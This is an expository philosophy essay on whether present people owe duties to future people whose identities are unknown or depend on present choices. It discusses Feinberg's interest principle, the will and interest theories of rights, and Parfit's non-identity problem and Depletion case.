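# Duties to future people based on foreseeable basic interests, without identifiable rights-holders

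## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Intergenerational justice is the part of moral and political philosophy about what the people of one period owe to the people of another, including people who do not exist yet. For example, suppose a town council must rebuild the dyke that protects a town below sea level this year. It can use clay, which will hold for several centuries, or a cheaper sand fill that its engineers expect to give way in about 150 years. Somebody will very probably be living behind the dyke by then, and will need dry ground, drinkable water and a functioning local authority just as today's residents do, but nobody can say who that will be. Does this predictable need put the council under a duty now, or does a duty of justice require a particular person whose right the council would violate by choosing sand?

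The need for dry ground is a *basic interest*, meaning a need that almost any human being has. It is also *identity-independent*, meaning that whoever lives behind the dyke in 150 years will have it, whichever particular people they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, predictions do not lose certainty at a constant rate as they reach further ahead, and some become more likely to be true, such as the prediction that a certain resource will have run out. Similarly, the prediction that the sand fill will have failed is more likely to be true of the year 2300 than of 2180. Other parts of the forecast are less certain, since the town may have moved uphill by then or acquired pumps that make the dyke unnecessary, so the council has to work with likelihoods.

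### Duties with and without a rights-holder

A duty is something that a person or institution must do, or must not do, whether or not it suits them. A right, in the sense that matters most here, is what someone has when another party owes them a duty. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) called this kind of right a claim. An employee has a claim to her wages exactly when her employer has a duty *to her* to pay them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives this example and a contrasting one, in which affluent people may have a moral duty to give some of their wealth to charity but do not owe that duty to any specific person.

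The employer's duty is a *directed duty*, and the employee is its *rights-holder*. The duty to give to charity is an *undirected duty*, which people owe to nobody in particular. A rich person who gives nothing may do wrong, but an employer who withholds wages does wrong and also wrongs the employee, who can expect an apology and compensation. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines directed duties by the fact that breaking them wrongs someone, and calls the question of what makes a duty directed towards one party, if any, rather than another the "direction problem". The dyke is an awkward case of this problem because the party to whom the duty would be owed does not exist yet.

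Philosophers disagree about whether anything valuable is missing when a duty has no rights-holder. Joel Feinberg imagined a legal system with just and reasonable duties to safeguard other people, in which nobody owes those duties to the people who benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, Feinberg thought such a system would be morally deficient even if everybody obeyed it, because its members could receive decent treatment but never claim it.

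Other writers treat the question as partly one of classification. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, reserve the word "justice" for what people owe each other, so an act can be just and still morally forbidden. On that usage, a council with only an undirected duty to use clay would act wrongly in choosing sand, but would do nobody an injustice. They acknowledge that the word has other common uses, including fairness and the moral permissibility of political structures. A duty of justice in one of those senses might not need a rights-holder.

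### What a right does for its holder

Whether the future resident could be a rights-holder depends partly on what rights are for, and two theories have competed over that for centuries.

According to the *will theory*, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. Someone who has received a promise can hold the promisor to it or let the promisor off, which is why the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a rights-holder as "a small scale sovereign". The resident of the 2170s has no such control. The council must choose between clay and sand this year, and the councillors will be long dead by the time the resident can insist on clay or say that sand would have been fine. Nothing can reverse this imbalance of power between people whose lives do not overlap, so a will theorist concludes that the resident has no right.

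Steiner and Vallentyne explain that, on the usual version of the theory, only beings who can make choices at a given time have rights at that time. The living would then have no duties of justice to people who will exist only after them, although they may still have undirected duties about the future. Steiner and Vallentyne concede that this is somewhat counterintuitive. Suppose that a fully formed adult will come into existence tomorrow, and that someone sets a time bomb today that is certain to kill her. She has a right not to be killed when the bomb goes off, so it seems at least arguable that setting it wronged her. They leave open whether it did. The bomb is an easier example than the dyke because the bomber and the victim will presumably be alive at the same time.

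The will theory also has trouble with people who already exist. Infants and comatose adults cannot waive or enforce anything, so on this theory they have no rights, not even a right against torture. The theory rules out rights that their holders cannot give up, and many people think the right not to be enslaved is one of these. Anyone who relies on the will theory to deny rights to future people has to accept these results or respond to them.

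The *interest theory* holds that a right protects its holder's interests. In legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a being that is capable of having rights has one when some aspect of its well-being is, other things being equal, reason enough to place others under a duty. The holder need not control anything, so a baby qualifies. The future resident seems to qualify too, because this year's decision will affect whether that person's house stays dry. But Steiner and Vallentyne say the theory has typically given present rights to those who "will definitely exist" later with significant interests. No particular resident of the 2170s meets that condition, unlike the time bomb's victim, whose future existence is stipulated.

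However, having an interest is not enough to have a right. A woman whose husband holds the winning lottery ticket has a strong interest in the payout, but no right that the lottery pay him. A right can also rest mainly on other people's interests. Raz accepted that a journalist's right to protect sources rests more on the general public's interest in independent media than on the journalist's own interest. An interest theorist therefore has to show that the future resident's interest is weighty enough to bind the council, which looks easier for an interest in dry ground than for one in a sea view.

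Libertarians also object that the interest theory, by basing rights on interests, might allow others to force people to do what is good for them, such as giving up smoking. Vallentyne has proposed a hybrid that protects a person's valid choices first and their interests only where there is no valid choice to respect. Future people have made no choices, so for them the hybrid gives the same result as the interest theory.

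A duty today that matches a right tomorrow may still seem odd. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, a statute gives the children of someone who has died an immediate right in the estate, although a court only later appoints the executor who must pay them. On this reading, a right can exist before the duty that matches it, though other legal philosophers dispute that. In the dyke case, the duty would instead have to exist before its rights-holder.

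### Harm, and whether a wrong needs a victim

Even a theory on which future people can have rights has to explain how an act today could violate those rights. The natural answer is that the act harms the people who hold them. Harm is ordinarily understood as *counterfactual harm*, meaning that an act harms a person when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg harms the cyclist, because the leg would not have been broken if the driver had stopped.

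An act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if they are no worse off than before. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines someone who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. Under a before-and-after test, this would not count as harm, because the child did not exist when the glass was left. It does count as harm under the counterfactual test, because the child would have been unhurt if the litterer had buried the glass safely.

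The *person-affecting principle* holds that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. On this principle, smashing a vase that nobody owns, values or will ever see is not wrong. Parfit's short version is that "what is bad must be bad for someone". The philosopher Jan Narveson's version is that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people". *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle only as a necessary condition for wrongness, so an act that is bad for someone may still be permissible.

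What the principle implies depends on the meaning of "bad for". If it means counterfactual harm, every wrong needs a victim who would have fared better under some other choice. A looser reading also counts *threshold harm*, in which an act causes a person to live below a fixed minimum, regardless of how that person would have fared otherwise. On impersonal views, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

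### Ignorance and contingency

People who say that nobody knows who will live behind the dyke may mean either of two difficulties. The first is *ignorance*, or not knowing who will live, and the second is *contingency*, the fact that our own choice helps determine who will live.

The glass in the wood is a case of ignorance without contingency. The litterer does not know which child will come by in a hundred years. But we may suppose that leaving the glass there does not change who has children with whom or when, so the same child walks through the wood either way. Parfit calls this a Same People Choice. Like the litterer, an archer who shoots into a distant wood and wounds a stranger does not know who the victim will be. Parfit thinks this is no excuse if the archer should have known that somebody might be there.

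Who will exist can be contingent on a choice even when we know who would result from each option. Suppose a couple at a fertility clinic has two frozen embryos, either of which would certainly develop into a healthy child. The couple knows which child each embryo would become, but their choice determines which child will exist. In bioethics, as in the paper *Human germline genome editing*, an intervention is "identity affecting" if it determines which of several possible individuals comes into existence. Any decision of this kind is an *identity-affecting choice*.

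Such choices are also common outside clinics. Each person grows from one egg and one sperm cell, so if a couple delays conception by a few months, they will have a different child. Public policy affects both when people conceive and with whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the Erasmus programme, which has supported university students' stays abroad since 1987.

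Herstein (2009), in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, takes the point about ignorance further and argues that, strictly speaking, there are no future individuals, because many of the events that will determine who they are have not happened yet. If so, there is not yet a fact about who they are for anyone to know. This still differs from contingency, because the missing events may be outside our control, as with the glass, or may depend partly on what we do.

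Both difficulties apply to the dyke. If the council chooses clay, which costs more, taxes rise, some couples leave town and others put off having a child. The effects spread with each generation, until perhaps nobody living there in the 2170s would have existed under the other choice. Our ignorance of who these people will be makes it hard to say to whom the council owes anything, and the contingency of their existence makes it hard to say what the council has done to them. If the people who lose their homes to the flood would never have existed had the council chosen clay, and their lives are worth living, then sand has not left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Under the person-affecting principle, it is then difficult to say why choosing sand was wrong, which is the core of the *non-identity problem*. Herstein argues that the problem seems to arise under both the will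 theory and the interest theory, so preferring the interest theory does not solve it.

### The order of the cases

Eight cases test these ideas, some of them thought experiments and others real laws or policies. Feinberg's case comes first because it is about ignorance, specifically whether people five centuries from now can have rights when no one knows their names. Parfit's Depletion case adds contingency, with a policy that lowers the quality of life for centuries and also changes who will live. The case of a shrinking aquifer tests threshold harm as a reply, since a minimum that everyone needs may give future people a complaint that does not depend on what would otherwise have happened. Nuclear waste is a practical problem in which the people at risk are whoever will live near the repository. It tests *role-based claims*, which belong to whoever fills a described position.

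Three cases from law and policy follow. Germany's climate order of 2021 rests on a duty that gives future people no rights, so it tests how much an undirected duty can do. The Maastricht Principles go further by ascribing human rights to people whom nobody can yet identify. Wales's future generations law raises the question of whether a duty to keep institutions in working order needs a rights-holder. Parfit's choice between two medical programmes comes last because it concerns the strength of a duty more than its existence. The issue there is whether a duty weighs less when breaking it leaves no one worse off than they would have been.

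## Feinberg's case: people five centuries from now whose names no one knows

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, asked whether it makes sense to say that people who will live five hundred years from now have rights against us. He took for granted that the world will still be there, that it will contain human beings much like us, and that we ought to care about them. Most people agree that we ought not to ruin their soil and air. Feinberg wanted to know whether we owe this to them, so that a generation that ruined the soil would wrong the people who later had to live on it, or whether the duty is not owed to anyone.

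### Which beings can have rights

Feinberg started from easier cases. People may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but only for the sake of visitors or the nation, because a building has no welfare of its own. A dog does have a welfare, so if a trustee embezzles money left in a will for its care, the trustee has cheated the dog, and someone else can say so on its behalf. The dog cannot go to court or understand what has happened, but neither can a baby, and babies have legal rights that adults claim for them.

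From such cases he drew the "interest principle", which says that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. He gave two reasons. Somebody must be able to represent a rights-holder, and nobody can represent a thing that has no interests. A rights-holder must also be able to benefit in its own person, and a thing without interests cannot be better or worse off. Feinberg thought that interests grow out of desires and aims, which require at least simple beliefs, so he denied rights to trees even though they need sunlight to grow.

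People born in the 2400s have no desires yet, so he also had to show that an interest can bind us before anyone has it. He relied on the law about unborn children. Someone can leave property to an unborn child, though the child's claim lapses if it dies before birth. A child injured by negligence before birth can sue afterwards. Feinberg described such rights as placeholders for the child's later rights, and compared them to a fence that protects a flower bed long before the flowers come up.

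His argument about the distant future then runs as follows:

1. Only beings that have, or can have, interests can have rights.
2. People will almost certainly be alive in five hundred years, and they will have interests in living space, fertile soil and fresh air.
3. What we do now can help or damage those interests.
4. We do not know who will have the interests, but we do know that somebody will.
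5. So it makes sense to say that those people have rights against us.
6. We ought to protect the soil and the air, and we owe this to later people for their own sake.
7. So later people do have rights against us.

The first five steps show only that it is coherent to say future people have rights. Step 6 is a moral judgement. Someone who wanted to protect the soil purely out of obedience to God could accept the first five steps and still deny that future people have rights.

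Step 4 deals with our ignorance of who future people will be. Feinberg thought the real difficulty was that our remote descendants are faceless and nameless to us, not that they are only potential people. Many more things have to happen before they exist than before a fetus becomes a child, but he held that it is just as certain that there will be some later generation as that any given fetus will be born. He answered the difficulty by pointing out that we can sometimes tell that shadowy shapes in the distance are human beings without knowing who they are or how many, and that this is enough to give us a duty not to throw bombs in their direction.

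Partridge (1990), in *On the Rights of Future Generations*, makes the same point with an abandoned mineshaft. A landowner who fails to cover it today may injure someone who walks by in eight years. The landowner has no idea who that will be, but clearly has a duty to that person. Partridge then asks why the walker should have a stronger right not to fall in than the walker's six-year-old child, who is not yet born when the landowner neglects the shaft.

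The comparison with distant figures is weakest in the child's case, because the figures already exist and the child does not. Herstein illustrates the difference with an archer who shoots an arrow into a crowded wood. If the arrow lands in five minutes, nobody knows whom it will hit, but the victim is one of the people in the wood, and the archer owes all of them a duty not to shoot. If it takes a hundred years to land, the victim does not exist when the archer shoots, and Herstein finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that the archer owed the duty to no one. Feinberg's bomb examples therefore show that people can have rights even if nobody knows their names, but not that people can have rights before they exist.

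### People who do not exist yet

Several philosophers think future people cannot have rights because they do not yet exist. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, reduces their argument to two premises: future people do not exist, and whatever does not exist cannot have rights. Richard De George thought the conclusion followed from the present tense of "to have". Ruth Macklin argued that rights belong to actual people, and that future generations are merely possible people. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek imagined somebody setting a bomb to go off in two hundred years. It will harm many people, but in their view it does not violate the victims' rights, because the victims did not exist when the bomber set it.

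In *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice*, published by Project Syndicate, Beckerman argued that unborn people "do not have legs, or hair, or a taste for Mozart", and that they do not have rights either. Decent people nevertheless take their successors' interests into account, he wrote, out of the same compassion that makes most of us recoil from killing somebody.

Beckerman and Feinberg would therefore both condemn the bomber, and they disagree only about whether the bomber owes the victims anything. Partridge thinks this matters a lot, because duties that match rights usually take priority. People pay their debts before they give to charity, even when the creditor is Exxon and the charity helps the very poor. If future people have rights, they will have reason to be indignant about a poisoned planet and no particular reason to be grateful for a healthy one.

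In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukas Meyer concedes De George's grammatical point that future people may have no rights now. But De George's conclusion matters only if presently existing rights alone can constrain what we do now, and Meyer sees no reason to accept that. People in 2474 will have rights based on the interests they have then, and we can already damage those interests. On this account, the person who sets Beckerman and Pasek's bomb violates its victims' rights when it explodes two centuries later. Prenatal injury law is similar in that the child sues over something that happened before it was born.

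In *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, Campos illustrates a problem with this reply using canned baby food. Suppose that regulations today govern cans that keep for so long that the babies who will eat the food have not yet been conceived. The manufacturer has a duty now, but nobody yet has a corresponding right. Campos accepts that the expected babies are a good reason to have the regulations, but denies that their later rights can make the regulations binding today. Anyone who thinks a directed duty needs a matching right at every moment must call the manufacturer's duty undirected, at least until the babies exist. A defender of Meyer's view can answer that what matters is whether somebody will be able to say "you wronged me". A baby who falls ill from the food will have that complaint, which an adult can make on the baby's behalf.

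Partridge defends the stronger claim that future people have rights now. He agrees with De George that they have no active rights, or rights to do things, because people who do not exist cannot do anything. But he thinks they can have passive rights, or rights not to be treated in certain ways, because these require no action by their holder. His example is the cedars of Lebanon, which the Phoenicians felled, bringing floods and silt down on the valleys below. According to Partridge, today's Lebanese had a right to the cedars. That right bound the Phoenicians but ended when the trees were gone, so the Romans, who found bare hills, had no duty to protect the forest. He admits that it sounds strange to say that living people had rights in antiquity, and allows that it may be better to speak of duties in such cases.

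Besides being strange, this has the problem that a right that exists now seems to need a holder now, and no one could hold the right when Herstein's slow arrow left the bow. Some writers assign the right to a class of future people, which is an issue for the Maastricht Principles.

Griffith prefers to say that future people do exist. *Eternalism* is the theory that past, present and future things are equally real and are located at different times, much as London and Tokyo are equally real and located in different places. If it is true, the people of 2474 exist, though not now, and they have rights at their own time that match duties at ours. Griffith doubts that anyone can make sense of a relation between a duty today and a right in 2474 unless both the people with the duty and the people with the right are real. But eternalism is contested, and we seem to manage with similar relations to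 the past without settling whether it is true. Feinberg pointed out that a life insurer still has a duty to pay after the policyholder dies. Some philosophers say that the dead policyholder still has a right to the payment, and others say that the duty continues after the right has ended, but few people conclude that the insurer may keep the money.

Meyer's version is easier to defend because it requires neither rights without holders nor a theory of time. It also leaves little disagreement with Beckerman, who accepts that future people will have rights once they are born. Meyer and Beckerman disagree only about whether those rights can cover what people did before then.

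### What later people will value

Even if people in 2474 will have rights, we still need some idea of what those rights are to. According to Könczöl's *Rights and Future Persons* (2023), Martin Golding argued in 1972 that the further ahead we look, the less sure we can be that later people will share our conception of a good life. By making sacrifices for them, we might give up interests we are sure of for interests we are only guessing at. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, give the example of wilderness, which people who grew up in cities may no longer care about. They add that later people will surely disagree among themselves about priorities, as we do.

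The usual response is to make a narrower claim, about basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these with preferences, which could change fundamentally. A person without food becomes apathetic, suffers organ damage and may die, regardless of nationality, social status or religion. Beyleveld and colleagues identify similar needs by asking what anyone must have to act at all. Someone who wants to paint and someone who wants to farm both need life, health, food, shelter and enough mental balance to act on a decision.

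This also fixes a weakness in Feinberg's version. He thought that interests come from desires, and the desires of people in 2474 are among the hardest things about them to predict. But if almost any desire depends on being alive and reasonably healthy, we can predict their interest in food and air without predicting any particular desire. In the terms of the first section, these interests are both basic and identity-independent.

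Könczöl raises a related doubt about representation. Feinberg said that people who speak up for future generations today genuinely represent their interests, but Könczöl finds it difficult to see how anyone could represent interests that depend on uncertain future events. This matters because the possibility of representation was one of Feinberg's two reasons for the interest principle. Limiting the claim to basic interests helps here too. A trustee can already look after money for the education of grandchildren not yet born without knowing what they will want to study. A spokesperson for the people of 2474 has an even stronger basis for arguing that they will need breathable air, but can only guess whether they will want wilderness or opera.

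Limiting later people's rights to basic interests means protecting less. We don't owe them wilderness, old buildings or minority languages as a matter of right, except where these serve a basic need. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that we presumably violate no one's rights by failing to pass on the valuable parts of our way of life. Beyleveld and colleagues recommend representing later people's rights and their likely preferences in different ways.

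As with the dyke, some uncertainty remains even about how to protect basic interests. Partridge thinks such doubts can properly affect what we do, but that distance in time alone should not. Later harm can be more certain than earlier harm. In 1990 he noted that chemicals already in the atmosphere were thinning the ozone layer, and that the damage would get worse for some time even if manufacturers stopped making them.

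### Using things up and replacing them

Feinberg's three examples differ in kind. Fresh air is close to being a need in itself, but fertile soil is a means of getting food, and people might one day grow their food without it. Even air is a need only for creatures like us. Beyleveld observes in *The Duties We Have to Future Generations?* that agents who lived in water would not need it. If the means of meeting a need can change, perhaps we are allowed to use up the present means and leave later people to find others.

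De George argued that if every future generation has a claim to oil and there is no limit to the number of generations, each person's share shrinks to a thimbleful. He also held that people have a right only to what is available when they live. On this view, just as cave dwellers had no right to electric light, people born after the oil has gone will have no right to oil. Beckerman took the same view of the dodo. We may regret that hunters deprived us of the chance to see one, but we would not say that they violated our rights.

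However, the condition that a thing must be available would, oddly, allow a generation to cancel its successors' claim to clean water by poisoning the water thoroughly enough. Griffith avoids this by asking whether a right can be satisfied at the time when the people who have the duty can act. Once the water is poisoned, nobody can make it clean again, but the people who poisoned it could have left it alone. Partridge draws a similar line between dinosaurs, which died out long before there was anyone to blame, and passenger pigeons, which people drove to extinction.

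De George's arithmetic is harder to answer if the right is to oil itself. The philosopher Douglas MacLean suggested that generations have to share fairly whatever makes a resource valuable, and Partridge adopts this. People want oil mainly for the heat, light and transport it provides, so a generation that burns it can still do its duty by developing other sources of these that later people can use. Partridge suggested biomass, solar cells and fusion reactors.

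On this view, substitution changes what the duty requires without removing the duty. Anyone who relies on a substitute needs good reason to think that it will exist in time and serve every function of the thing it replaces. The Lebanese forests supplied timber, but felling them also led to floods, which imported timber would not have prevented. Where there is no realistic substitute, as with a breathable atmosphere, we have to preserve the thing itself.

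Beckerman was more confident, arguing from history and economic theory that there is no danger of our depriving later people of an essential resource, and that good institutions would help them far more than "a bit more oil or whatever". Feinberg could accept the point about institutions, because protection by working institutions is also a basic interest, and Partridge puts just institutions first on his list of what later people will need. But Beckerman's claim that there is no danger is a forecast, and it may hold for oil, which has several possible replacements, but fail for a particular river or aquifer.

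### If nobody comes to exist

Feinberg called the rights of future people "contingent", meaning that they depend on those people coming to exist. If there are going to be people in 2474, we must look after the soil for them, but it does not follow that we must make sure there are any. Living people have an interest in fertile soil, but nobody has an interest in coming to exist, since until then there is nobody to have it.

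He tested this with an example he admitted was wildly improbable. Everyone alive agrees never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world has converted to a religion that forbids sex, and within a few decades humanity dies out. Feinberg thought this would be a deeply moving tragedy but was inclined to say it would violate no one's rights. Nobody could complain on behalf of later generations, because they would never exist to be wronged.

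It matters that the agreement is universal and voluntary, because people who wanted children would have a complaint of their own if a government imposed childlessness on them. Beyleveld reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Other things being equal, a generation must either leave its successors no worse off than itself in the basic conditions for acting, or see to it that it has no successors. But Beyleveld adds that other things are not equal, because people are born and die at different times. A decision to stop having children therefore affects the rights of people already alive. The youngest of them would grow old with nobody to produce their food or nurse them, and Feinberg's example avoids this problem only because they have all agreed to it.

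Because these rights are conditional, Feinberg's view does not imply a right to exist. Critics sometimes argue that if future people had rights against us, those rights would have to include one. That would be absurd, since every childless couple would then be wronging the children they never had. But Feinberg's view does not explain why the end of humanity would be so deplorable. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the explanation may lie in what we owe to past and present people, many of whose projects make sense only if others come after them. A duty of that kind would benefit future people without being owed to them.

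### Choices that change who the later people are

Conditional rights address the fact that whether there will be any future people depends on us. Feinberg did not discuss how our choices also help determine who those people will be. He wrote that we can affect later people's interests "for better or worse", which is easiest to understand if the same people will exist whatever we choose and will fare better under one choice than another. The distant figures fit this description because they are there whether or not anyone throws a bomb, and they will be unhurt if nobody does.

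Suppose instead that a government adopts a farming policy that will exhaust the soil within five hundred years. Like the council's choice between clay and sand, the policy also changes who will be born. Call one of the people living on the exhausted soil Ana. Feinberg's argument still applies to her up to a point. She has an interest in fertile soil, the government could have predicted that someone would have that interest, and it doesn't matter that nobody knew her name. But a gentler policy would not have given Ana fertile soil, because she would never have been born. This is the non-identity problem again, and Parfit's Depletion case involves a similar policy.

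To maintain that the government violated Ana's right, Feinberg would need to explain how an act can violate a right without leaving the right-holder worse off than she would otherwise have been. His essay neither gives such an explanation nor rules one out. Partridge, who also separates ignorance from contingency, recognises this gap and asks his readers to assume, for the rest of his argument, that the difficulty about contingency has a solution. His own solution, which he only summarises there, is that moral principles bind us to people in general and not to particular individuals. That would explain why the government was wrong to exhaust the soil, but it is less clear that it would give Ana a complaint of her own.

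## Parfit's Depletion case: a policy that changes who will live

In the Depletion case, Parfit imagines a community that must decide whether to conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for the next two centuries. After that, for many centuries, people live much worse than people would have lived if the community had conserved the resources, because they have to find alternatives. In one version, which Parfit calls Lesser Depletion, these later people still live much better than we do now. In another, Greater Depletion, they live about as well as we will on average over the next century.

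Parfit thinks the community has a moral reason to conserve. He argues that the obvious explanation, that Depletion is bad for the people who come later, is false because those people would never have existed under Conservation.

### How a policy changes who is born

Parfit claims that if your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have been someone else. He chose a cautious figure because he wanted a claim that people with different theories of identity could all accept. A delay of a few seconds would almost certainly have meant a different sperm cell, but the egg might have been the same.

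Suppose the resource is fertile soil, as in the farming policy that leaves Ana with exhausted fields in 2474. Like the council's choice between clay and sand, the policy affects who has children with whom, and when. For instance, a young man stays on a farm that would otherwise have closed, and so never meets the woman he would have married in the city. The share of people who owe their existence to the policy grows "like ripples in a pool" until, after one or two centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born under the other policy. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

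Jörg Tremmel thinks philosophers exaggerate this effect. In *The scope of the non-identity problem* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2019), he traces an imaginary child born in 2020 back to a forest-planting scheme in 1968, the cold summer of 1816 and a roof tile that killed a Roman legionary in the year 20. The child would not exist if any one of these events had not happened. But Tremmel thinks a climate policy is too minor, among countless other influences, to count as a cause of anybody's existence, just as a judge listing the causes of a car fire would not include the oxygen in the air.

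Jonas Harney replies in the same issue that past influences are common to all the options. The roof tile has already fallen whichever policy a government now picks, so it cannot reduce the difference the choice makes. Thomas Bontly adds that the size of this difference depends on which policies we compare. Compared with doing nothing more about climate change, limiting warming to 1.5°C would change what jobs people do, where they live and how they travel, and Bontly expects entirely different people to be born "in fairly short order". The difference between aiming for 1.5°C and aiming for 2°C would be smaller.

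The non-identity problem arises whenever a person who suffers under one policy would not have existed under the other, because the other policy would not have given that person a better life. This is so even if Tremmel is right that no court would call a fuel tax the cause of someone's birth.

### The argument, with figures

Suppose that a million people live in the community today, and that a million will live there in 2474 under either policy. Under Depletion, Ana is one of them. Under Conservation, neither Ana nor any of her contemporaries ever exists, and a different million people live there, including Ben. The invented figures below measure how well each person's life goes as a whole, with zero as the point at which a life stops being worth living. For simplicity, they leave out the generations in between.

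| | Conservation | Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person alive today | 70 | 73 |
| Ana and each of her contemporaries | never exist | 40 |
| Ben and each of his contemporaries | 90 | never exist |

Ana is worse off than people today, so this is harsher than either of Parfit's versions. She often goes short of food, but her life is still worth living. The non-identity problem then runs as follows:

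1. If the community had chosen Conservation, Ana and her contemporaries would never have existed.
2. Their lives are worth living.
3. Someone whose life is worth living is not worse off than if they had never existed.
4. So Depletion does not make Ana or her contemporaries worse off than they would have been.
5. Depletion does not make anyone else who ever lives worse off, since people alive today gain from it and Ben never exists.
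6. An act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
7. So it is not wrong to choose Depletion.

Steps 4 and 7 follow from the other five. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) also counts five premises that seem plausible but lead to a conclusion that seems implausible. Anyone who thinks choosing Depletion is wrong has to reject at least one of them.

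Depletion is not worse for Ana than Conservation. If causing someone to exist can benefit them, which Parfit leaves open, Depletion benefits her. Otherwise, it is neither better nor worse for her.

Ben would not have fared better under Depletion, but everybody alive today would have, by 3 points. Oddly, then, the only people who can say that they would have been better off under the other policy are the ones who sacrifice something to conserve. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, applies this point to the Pareto criterion, which recommends any policy that is better for some people and worse for nobody. Preventing climate change fails this test compared with doing nothing, because it makes present people somewhat worse off and seems to make no particular future person better off.

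### A need that is predictable but could not have been better met

Everything Feinberg predicted about people five centuries from now can be true in this case. Somebody will live in the community in 2474 and need food, and we can foresee that Depletion will leave this need badly met. But the sentence "the people of 2474 will eat better if we conserve" is true only if "the people of 2474" means whoever lives then, just as "the prime minister" can mean a different person after an election. It is false if the phrase refers to particular people. Ana would not eat better under Conservation, and Ben would not eat worse under Depletion, because neither would exist under the other policy.

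Parfit compares this to a general who makes sure he is always on the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Conservation makes the people of 2474 better fed in a way that resembles changing sides, because different people would then be alive in 2474.

By foreseeing basic interests, the community can therefore know what people will need and which policy will provide it, but this does not show that anybody loses something under the other policy. Even if the community knew exactly who would live under each policy, as the couple choosing between two embryos does, it would be just as hard to say whom Depletion makes worse off.

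The political scientist Michael Rose, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review, doubts that this matters in politics. He argues that governments can consider only the general interests of future people, and that they mostly treat living citizens' interests in the same aggregated way. His argument explains how a ministry can plan for 2474 without knowing who will live then, but it doesn't explain to whom, if anyone, the ministry owes that planning.

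Appealing to rights may not explain what is wrong with depletion. According to Parfit, future people could at most claim a right to opportunities or a quality of life equal to other generations'. This might provide some objection to Greater Depletion, though he suspects that people who are glad to be alive would waive such a right. It provides no objection to Lesser Depletion, whose supposed victims are much better off than we are. Appealing to basic interests doesn't provide one either, since everyone in Lesser Depletion presumably has enough water, food and shelter. Anyone who thinks that the community still has a reason to conserve needs another basis for it.

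### Comparing the lives of whoever exists

In 1984, Parfit responded by rejecting the assumption that a wrong must make somebody worse off. He proposed instead a principle he called Q, which says that when two outcomes contain equal numbers of people, the one whose members have the lower quality of life is worse. Under Q, a million people at 40 is a worse outcome than a million at 90, even though they are different people. Q is *impersonal*, meaning that it does not depend on whether an outcome is better or worse for anybody in particular.

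Q supports an undirected duty to conserve but gives Ana no complaint of her own. She can say only that it would have been better if other people had lived instead of her. Parfit accepted this awkward consequence. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a bad start in life, when she could have waited and given a different child a better one. If it is true beforehand that waiting would be better, it must be true afterwards that it would have been better if she had waited. Parfit thought her son could accept this, because it does not imply that his existence is bad or that his mother ought rationally to regret having him.

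A bigger limitation is that Q applies only when the same number of people would live in either outcome. Suppose three million people would live in 2474 under Depletion, still at 40 points each, and one million under Conservation at 90. Q does not rank these outcomes. Depletion has the higher total, 120 million points to 90 million. But ranking outcomes by their totals leads to what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

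Comparing averages gives the expected verdict, since 90 is more than 40. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an average view implausibly prohibits having a very happy child if the people who already exist are even happier. Parfit said that a full solution would need a wider theory, which he called Theory X, and admitted that he did not have one.

### Benefits to different people

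In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, published after his death, Parfit (2017) called his earlier reliance on impersonal principles "a bad mistake". He now held that causing someone to exist with a life worth living is good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He called this an *existential benefit*. He argued that a good life can be good for the person who has it without being better for them than some alternative, just as having friends is good in itself and not merely because it is better than having none.

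Under Parfit's new *Wide Principle*, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not the same people exist in both. Depletion gives each of Ana's contemporaries a life worth 40 points, while Conservation would have given each of Ben's contemporaries a life worth 90. Depletion is therefore less good for people, although it is worse for nobody.

Ana still has no complaint, because on this view Depletion benefits her. Parfit defends this view with two imaginary women. Any child Sarah has will die at forty from a disease that causes no earlier trouble. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who will live to eighty. According to Parfit, most people would think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. If Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as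 Sarah treats hers. So the objection to Clare's choice must be that she could have had another child with a longer life.

If Depletion is like Clare's choice, the community's duty to conserve is not owed to Ana, and it cannot be owed to Ben, who will never exist. But Sarah's child can have a good life before dying at forty, without lacking anything basic. Parfit allows that an appeal to the child's rights might be plausible if the disadvantage were so great that it was doubtful whether the child's life was worth living. Ana's case is in between, because her life is worth living but she does not have enough food. The comparison with Sarah is therefore more convincing for Lesser Depletion than for Ana's case, where someone might say that the community owed her a minimum.

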